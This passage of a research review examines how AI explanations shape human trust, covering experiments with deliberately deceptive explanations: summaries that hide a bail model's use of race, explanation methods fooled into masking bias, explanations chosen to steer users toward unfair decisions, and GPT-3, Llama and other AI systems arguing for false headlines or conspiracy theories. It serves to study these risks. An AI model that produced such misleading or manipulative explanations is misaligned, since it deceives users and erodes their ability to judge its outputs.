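The plan was slightly more popular than the plain steps, but people were much worse at finding errors in it. Lim and colleagues also warn that the popular structured formats led to more false alarms. The evidence for this is weak, since the rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent correspond to about 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24. The difference in finding the faulty step is too large to dismiss for the same reason, though the formats also differed in length and wording.

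Participants in both experiments were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is not asked this, and may not read the reasoning at all if the answer looks right.

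## Explanations that mislead users

An explanation is deceptive if it misleads people about the system that produced it or about the question it answers, whether or not anyone intended it to. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong account of its method. A program that misreads a scan may show exactly which regions it relied on. That explanation is faithful, but a doctor who finds it convincing will reach the wrong diagnosis.

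Palod and colleagues studied false trust that arose unintentionally. Other researchers have deliberately written or selected misleading explanations to see how far users would follow them. An adversarial explanation is a deceptive explanation designed to keep users trusting a wrong output.

### False descriptions of how a model decides

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students whether they would let a model help judges decide on bail. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime before trial. All the students claimed at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 claimed in-depth knowledge.

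The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should ignore. They objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider whether defendants had been in jail before and whether they had ever failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to consider.

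In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries of it, and then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
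| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten people, so 9.1 per cent was probably one student out of eleven. Even in groups this small, the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between 70 and 88 per cent could come from one or two people.

The fourth column shows fidelity, the share of defendants for whom the summary and the model give the same prediction. Fidelity compares outputs, so it can't establish that an explanation is faithful. A summary can have high fidelity and still be false because other facts can stand in for race. In an extreme case, if every defendant from the north of a city were of one race and every defendant from the south of another, a summary that used only addresses would match every prediction of a model that used only race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading summary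 can have perfect fidelity, and show that misleading summaries with high fidelity are possible when the permitted facts contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden ones.

Nearly all the students sensibly rejected the model when they knew it used race. But a model that followed the most popular summary would have made the same prediction for 98% of defendants. Removing race from the rules would have changed the stated reasons far more than the results. To tell whether a model treats two groups differently, a reader needs its results for each group, which a list of rules doesn't provide.

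The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race still trusted the model. Six other students could explore the model by asking, for instance, how it made predictions for defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed it. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how much exploring a model helps.

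Lakkaraju and Bastani made their own misleading summaries, but standard explanation methods can also mislead users. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built extremely biased models for which both of these common methods produced innocent-looking explanations. A developer can therefore hide a model's bias by changing the model, without altering the explanation method.

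### Explanations chosen for their effect on users

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) used a model of users' behaviour to choose explanations. Participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or looked for bias or toxic content in short texts. The AI advising them was right between 62 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

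Li and Yin recorded how 272 people made these decisions with the AI's recommendations and various feature attributions. They trained a small neural network to predict the decisions, and its predictions were correct 65 to 79 per cent of the time. They then used the network to find explanations that should push users towards a chosen decision. Each explanation had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but the researchers chose it without access to the AI model. It therefore gave users no reliable information about how the AI had reached its recommendation.

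New participants saw these explanations or ordinary ones from LIME or SHAP, always with the same AI recommendations. In one experiment, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. For example, they chose explanations that would lead users to see men as high earners and women as low earners. One of their two measures of fairness was:

false positive rate difference = share of low-earning women whom users took for high earners − share of low-earning men whom users took for high earners

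A difference of zero means that users mistake low earners for high earners equally often among men and women. The other measure compares how often they make the opposite mistake. The manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair on income and reoffending by the first measure, and on biased texts by the second. The effect on toxic texts was borderline on the first measure. Li and Yin conclude that such explanations can easily influence people, but they report an effect on only one of the two measures in each task. This is good evidence that the explanations can influence users, but weaker evidence that anyone can control the result precisely.

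In a second experiment, the researchers chose explanations to steer users towards the answer most likely to be right. They estimated that answer from the AI's recommendation and a person's independent judgement. Combining the two was generally more accurate than using either alone. In three of the four tasks, these users made more accurate decisions than users given LIME or SHAP explanations. The exception was the task involving toxic texts, in which people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

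These explanations resemble the ones Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined, which misrepresented the model but improved users' decisions. The improvement is real, but it may not have required misleading anyone. Li and Yin had an estimate of the right answer that was better than the AI's recommendation, and they conveyed it indirectly through the explanations. They could have shown users the estimate itself, but no group in the experiment saw it.

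In both experiments, participants rated the manipulated explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for usefulness, transparency and several other qualities. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally don't notice anything wrong. However, each participant saw only one type of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. With 46 to 92 people per group, the experiments could also reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, so a smaller drop in the ratings could have gone unnoticed.

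### Arguments for false headlines

The law students and Li and Yin's participants were misinformed about a model, but other experiments have tested what happens when an AI system argues for something untrue. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) had 128 people judge 14 news headlines before and after reading an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had written two explanations for each headline, one supporting the correct verdict and one supporting the wrong verdict. The table shows participants' accuracy, adjusted for how sure they were.

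| Headlines | Before the explanation | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53% | 84% | 42% |
| False | 63% | 79% | 26% |

Averaged over the two rows, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. This fits the paper's title, but the paper reports no direct test of whether they were equally convincing. Its null results are about who participants thought had written the explanations. Participants were about as accurate when they thought the writer was a human fact-checker (56.1 per cent) as when they thought it was an AI system (57.6 per cent), and they reported similar trust in both.

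Everyone in that experiment received a verdict and reasons for it together, so the reasons may have contributed little. The team separated them in a larger, preregistered experiment. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people rate 20 headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons by GPT-3. The 11,780 final ratings gave these averages, calculated from the paper's regression:

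| AI's feedback | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Correct verdict with reasons | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with reasons | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

The paper states that a wrong verdict changed belief in false headlines by 0.71 and in true ones by −1.72. The first figure is right, but the second is an interaction term, which is the difference between the effects on true and false headlines. The effect on true headlines is the sum of the two:

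0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01

The paper's figures for adding deceptive reasons, 0.32 and −0.72, are both interaction terms, so neither is the effect of simply adding those reasons. The 0.32 compares the effect of reasons for a wrong verdict with the effect of reasons for a correct one. In the table, adding reasons to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.25.

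The wrong verdict therefore caused most of the total change, and the reasons accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of it. But people who saw only a wrong verdict still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones on average, while those who also saw reasons found the false headlines slightly more believable.

Another 610 people rated trivia statements, and adding reasons to the verdict had no significant further effect. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48 and lowered belief in true ones from 3.81 to 2.43. People may have accepted the verdict without needing reasons because they had little basis for judging trivia themselves.

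Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, moving people's ratings 0.40 points further on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and a simpler reason for the difference could be that deceptive explanations had more room to move ratings. If someone first rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

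People changed their minds more after deceptive explanations, but their final ratings agreed with the AI more after honest ones. When the AI argued that a headline was true, people rated true headlines 3.77 and false ones 2.64. When it argued that a headline was false, they rated false headlines 1.61 and true ones 2.36.

### Logic, reflection and knowledge

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be correct. Suppose a false headline says that every hospital in a city closed last year. "This is true because the government closed every hospital in the country last year" is a valid explanation, even though the government did no such thing. "This is true because hospitals are expensive to run" is invalid because the high cost of running hospitals doesn't prove that any of them closed.

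People were less inclined to believe false headlines when the deceptive explanation was invalid. The average rating in the regression was 2.35 with invalid explanations and 2.58 otherwise. Validity made almost no difference for true headlines. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper describes an analysis of only the ratings made with explanations, but its table counts all 11,780 ratings. The study also had only 28 deceptive explanations for headlines, so each comparison depends on a small number of texts.

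Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Such training might help, since Park and colleagues found that readers often overlooked a missing step in an AI's reasoning. But it would not protect readers from a valid argument that starts from a false claim. To reject the argument about the hospitals, a reader has to know that the government did not close them.

The researchers also gave participants three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers to measure whether people stop to think. Earlier research had linked high scores to spotting fake news. In this experiment, the scores did not significantly influence how much wrong verdicts or deceptive reasons affected people. Three questions are a crude measure, though, so the result is weak evidence that reflection doesn't help.

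People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive reasons. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. Similarly, people who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its wrong verdicts, but they reported their trust at the end, and having followed the AI could have influenced their answers.

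### The trust miscalibration gap

GPT-3 is now very old, and Danry and colleagues used only a selection of its explanations. *When AI Persuades* describes a test of adversarial explanations from a newer model, Llama 3.3. The study had 205 people read 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, and said whether they had based the rating on the explanation, their own knowledge or their view of AI. The main measure was:

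trust miscalibration gap = average trust when the AI is wrong − average trust when it is right

A gap of zero means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a negative gap means they trust right answers more. Despite its name, the gap is closer to a measure of discrimination than of trust calibration. Like d′, it is zero for someone who rates every answer a 7 or every answer a 1.

The paper claims that users trusted adversarial and honest explanations almost equally, with average trust ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. These averages include only the ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, about 65 per cent of the total. Across all ratings, the averages were about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a difference of 0.37. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

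Selecting ratings in this way makes them more likely to come out nearly equal. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong will probably cite their own knowledge as the reason for distrusting it, so many of the remaining ratings will come from people who couldn't tell. Even so, the result shows that explanations did little to help people who depended on them notice errors. The gap of −0.37 in the full figures is also small, only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, d′ would be about 0.2.

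The gap varied greatly with the difficulty of the questions and their subject:

| Questions | Trust when wrong | Trust when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
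| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

People distrusted wrong answers to easy questions, probably because they often knew the right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The results for medicine and business were even worse, and the paper suggests that explanations in these fields can sound factual and authoritative even when they are wrong. But the paper analyses difficulty and subject separately, so if the medical questions were harder for participants than the history questions, difficulty would explain some of the apparent effect of subject.

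Right and wrong answers also came from different mixes of subjects. Mathematics and logic accounted for 15 per cent of the ratings of wrong answers but 9 per cent of the ratings of right ones. Giving every subject equal weight would widen the overall gap slightly, to nearly −0.45.

The experiment can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations, because every wrong answer came with an explanation meant to persuade. People might have trusted the wrong answers just as much without one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people only slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. It is also somewhat unclear what the ratings mean, because the paper treats them as trust in the AI's answer, but its sample question is about trust in the explanation. The study did not measure reliance, because participants did not choose answers of their own.

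The paper also compares styles of explanation and concludes that the most dangerous ones look like expert communication. Explanations that cited sources earned more trust in nearly every subject, which agrees with Łajewska and Balog's results. The ranking of combinations of styles is much less reliable. Each of the 126 possible combinations had an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right answers. The best combination had a gap of 0.91, but chance alone could produce a top score about that high even if all the combinations were equally persuasive.

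Participants aged 18 to 24 had a gap of only −0.14, compared with −0.48 to −0.60 for the age groups between 25 and 64. The paper also describes people who already trusted AI as especially vulnerable, but by its own measure, those who trusted it strongly were better than any other trust group at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated wrong answers fairly highly (4.61) but right answers much higher (5.78). Only about five people were in this group, so neither conclusion is secure.

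### Repeated exposure

Participants' trust fell by about 0.005 points with each question, or 0.2 points over the whole session. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made no difference to the next rating. The paper reports a much larger effect after long streaks, with average trust at 4.1 after participants had detected one adversarial explanation and about 2.0 after ten in a row.

This finding is partly circular because the paper counts any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. Suppose some participants rate every explanation 2 and the others rate every explanation 6. Only the first group will ever have ten detections in a row, so the average trust rating after such a streak will be 2, even though nobody's trust has changed.

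The paper also reports that trust rose to 5.8 after ten harmless explanations in a row. Each participant saw only ten right answers, randomly mixed with 30 wrong ones. The chance of seeing all ten in a row is about one in 27 million, so these streaks must be runs of high ratings. They show that people who give high ratings tend to keep giving them, but they are weak evidence on whether good explanations restore trust.

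A better test is to assign people at random to a system with a good or bad record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. Some had an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, some had one that always argued for the wrong answer, and some had one that was right half the time.

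When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the rates were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in this condition. Reliance was high at the start and fell only when people had evidence of errors.

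The researchers had chosen difficult questions. In a preliminary test, students got 47 per cent right, which is no better than guessing, so participants had little chance of catching the assistant's mistakes themselves. The Beta model predicts a similar result for people who miss every error.

### Persuasion by AI in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. On political issues, the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The AI systems' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed. This suggests that the amount of information matters, as the length of explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

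In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, an AI that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. People's trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking with the AI that promoted the theory than with the one that argued against it.

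After the AI corrected its false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. This debriefing was more thorough than Danry and colleagues', which told people only that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments, which made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Belief still rose by 4.6 points, although only 6 per cent of the AI's checkable claims were clearly false.

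## Evidence from medicine, lending and policing

Most participants in the experiments described so far were crowd workers with little special knowledge of the headlines or exam questions they were given. Doctors have followed a lot of wrong advice from medical AI, even though their years of training in the decisions it is meant to support should make them better than crowd workers at noticing when its reasons are poor. In at least one large experiment, doctors also ignored nearly all the correct advice that could have helped them.

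### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

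Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, and the average accuracy was 73.0 per cent. For the next six patients, they saw an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0 per cent baseline, in percentage points.

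| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models, but the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, more than half of the original loss. The figures don't suggest that explanations simply made clinicians accept more advice, since accuracy with the biased model would then have fallen further.

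The researchers presented one of the biased models as a pneumonia detector, but it actually predicted a patient's age. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat map highlighted the patient's collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. Pneumonia affects the lungs, and this patient did not have it, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

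The heat map correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. It resembles the word list that exposed the flaw in the program for sorting messages about Christianity and atheism. But a model can reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and a clinician who ignored the heat map would still have had to read the X-ray correctly.

Wrong AI advice can also mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,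 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Over a longer period, radiologists might lose trust in an AI that was wrong this often, particularly if they learned the true results.

### Wrong advice from language models

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, half received suggestions without errors, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second.

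The newsletter calls this a 14-point reduction, although the two averages differ by 11.6 points. The larger figure may be adjusted for other differences between the groups. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 points. The newsletter also attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The trial shows that physicians did worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but it can't show whether they would have done better without AI.

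In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

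| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with short answers. The benefit seems to have come mainly from cases where GPT-4 was right.

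Some of the benefit also came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group. But in the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Radiologists were right in 94 per cent of these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 96 per cent with the ranked list and 90 per cent with the short answer.

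When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists shown the ranked list still ended up with it most of the time. This is the more surprising result, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, and the four alternatives might be expected to make them doubt the first. The comparison between formats is weak, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each one and no format produced more than seven wrong first diagnoses. The researchers also counted every final diagnosis that matched GPT-4's, including any mistakes that radiologists would have made by themselves.

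### Sources that seem to support the answer

A doctor who can't tell whether an AI's diagnosis is right may still be able to check its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question and links its answer to the passages it found. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer.

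Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They switched to right advice after a wrong first answer 64.3 per cent of the time (RAIR) and kept a right first answer despite wrong advice 64.6 per cent of the time (RSR). Both rates depended heavily on what physicians thought of the sources.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
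|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Physicians who saw support in the sources were much more willing to change their answers, whether CORA was right or wrong. The signal detection criterion c falls from about 0.9 in the second row to about −0.6 in the first, a large shift towards acceptance. The paper treats this shift as a safety risk, and it would be one for the patients affected by those 15 wrong answers.

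Support from the sources was still a good sign that CORA was right. CORA answered 92.9 per cent of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated the question saw support in at least one source, compared with 65.8 per cent when they saw none. It was therefore sensible for a doctor to give more weight to supported answers, even though this occasionally led to a mistake.

The counts also show that physicians erred more often by keeping a wrong answer than by giving up a right one ("false reliance"). In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of these and gave up a right one in 17. They ended up with the right answer in 141, whereas following CORA every time would have given 171. To justify their caution, giving up a right answer would have to be about twice as harmful as keeping a wrong one.

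The experiment can't show how much of the improvement in accuracy was due to the sources, because every answer came with sources and no group saw answers alone. The sources may have contributed little. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

### When doctors ignore good advice

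Caution did far more harm in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). In it, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The researchers controlled whether the advice was right, but did not compare different explanations.

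The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 10 per cent of the cases where they had first been wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). They kept their own answer in 86 per cent of the cases where they had first been right and the AI was wrong (487 of 569). On average, the advice raised their accuracy by about one percentage point.

The second figure means that dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14 per cent of the cases where they could have, which is more often than they switched to right advice. They therefore resisted wrong advice because they were generally reluctant to change their answers, not because they could recognise errors. Küper and colleagues report that dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong, by a tenth of a standard deviation, but the counts of changed answers don't show this. One possible reason is that dermatologists were less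 confident on the images that the AI got wrong, even when their first answer was correct.

If the dermatologists had followed every piece of advice, they would have corrected 1,384 wrong answers and changed 569 right answers to wrong ones. That net gain of 815 across the experiment's 5,352 decisions would have raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but it rose by one. The missed gain depends on the researchers' mix of right and wrong advice, and the possible gain from a hospital's own AI might be much larger or smaller.

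Dermatologists in both experiments answered before they saw the advice, so attachment to a first answer can't by itself explain why RAIR was 10 per cent in one and 64 per cent in the other. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had sources to read, and rating those sources may have made them take the advice more seriously. Their questions were also about written cases, which a guideline might settle. Dermatologists are used to judging lesions by eye, and a diagnosis without supporting evidence gives them little reason to look again.

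Experience may matter too. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, though the effect was small. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 participants. Six found that AI improved non-experts' performance more than experts', two found the opposite, and nine found similar gains for both groups. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Experts have more knowledge to check advice against, but they may also dismiss advice that would have corrected them, so a hospital would need to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

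### How many studies tested wrong advice

Reviews of medical research often look more favourable to explanations than the experiments above. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Higher trust was reported in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and better decisions, usually meaning more accurate diagnoses, in 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured those.

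These totals can include improvements that came from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. One of the review's examples of a positive effect is an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent when they worked alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted parts of the scan. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the highlighting made no significant difference.

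About two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60 per cent to be at high risk of bias. Only one of the most reliable studies tested explanations during real clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate AI with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

Only 11 of the 51 studies considered whether explanations might lead clinicians to accept wrong predictions, and only six tested this explicitly. Two of the six found that explanations made decisions safer, both with designs intended to make clinicians think more carefully. Two found harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the AI classifications that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

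If all of the AI's advice in a study is correct, the study can't show whether users judged the advice better or just accepted it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that accuracy improved, but all of the AI's advice was correct. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends that future studies test incorrect advice.

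Wrong advice gets more attention in Jackson and colleagues' review, perhaps because they excluded small studies. Thirteen of their 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately. The effects of explanations were also less encouraging:

| Effect of explanations | Improved or increased | No effect | Worsened or decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' performance (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
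| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In two of the three studies that found a fall in trust, trust fell when the AI was explaining wrong advice, which is when users should trust the AI less. But in three other studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes.

Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of a decision about a particular patient worked better than general explanations of a model. One study found better performance with them, and another found more agreement with the AI. When the AI's recommendation was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, who may have been less able to judge whether the reasons were good.

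*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely and included 140 studies. Of the 53 that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation, 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or overreliance, and some reported both. Only 57 of the 140 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those used clinicians' own reports.

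Interviews can show what clinicians mean when they report trust. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model that suggests which of four disorders to treat a patient for. The psychologists liked seeing the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each prediction, which resembled their own reasoning. They were willing to use the model to screen patients before a clinician interviews them, but wanted safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk.

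These psychologists' trust had what Lee and See call high specificity, because they trusted the model for one use and not as a whole. It is unclear whether they would have caught its errors, because the patients were invented and an explanation can resemble clinical reasoning without being faithful or leading to the right conclusion.

Nearly all the medical evidence comes from artificial settings. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinics, and 12 used a simulated AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases, in which all the information is available from the start. In a real consultation, advice can arrive while the doctor is still asking questions, so a wrong suggestion might also affect what the doctor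 asks next.

### A chatbot that explains loan decisions

Doctors could not ask the AI to clarify most of the explanations in the medical experiments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people would rely on an AI more appropriately if they could question it. The 306 participants were online workers, not loan officers. Each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income, credit history and loan size, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

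One group saw only the prediction. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP scores and the smallest change in an application that would reverse the prediction. A third received the same explanations from a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions. A fourth used the same chatbot with an added feature that compared the reasons behind the prediction with the participant's own. The fifth could ask questions freely in a GPT-4 chatbot.

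| Interface | Final agreement with AI | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that compares reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All the interfaces with explanations increased agreement with the AI and significantly lowered RSR, meaning that participants abandoned more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Only the menu chatbot significantly raised RAIR. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the 70 per cent that participants would have scored by accepting every prediction. Participants who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those who saw only predictions.

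RSR was significantly lower with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard. The exact figures are uncertain because the AI was wrong about only three of ten applicants, so each person's RSR depended on at most three decisions. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Still, the difference of 46 percentage points between the GPT-4 group and the group without explanations is very large.

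Fluent conversation didn't teach people more about the model. The researchers asked participants which three facts had mattered most to their decisions, and compared the answers with the model's own ranking. The answers matched significantly less well with the GPT-4 chatbot than with any other explanation interface. This is an imperfect test of understanding, because participants can understand a model and still disagree with it about what matters in a loan application, but it gives no sign that the extra time improved their understanding.

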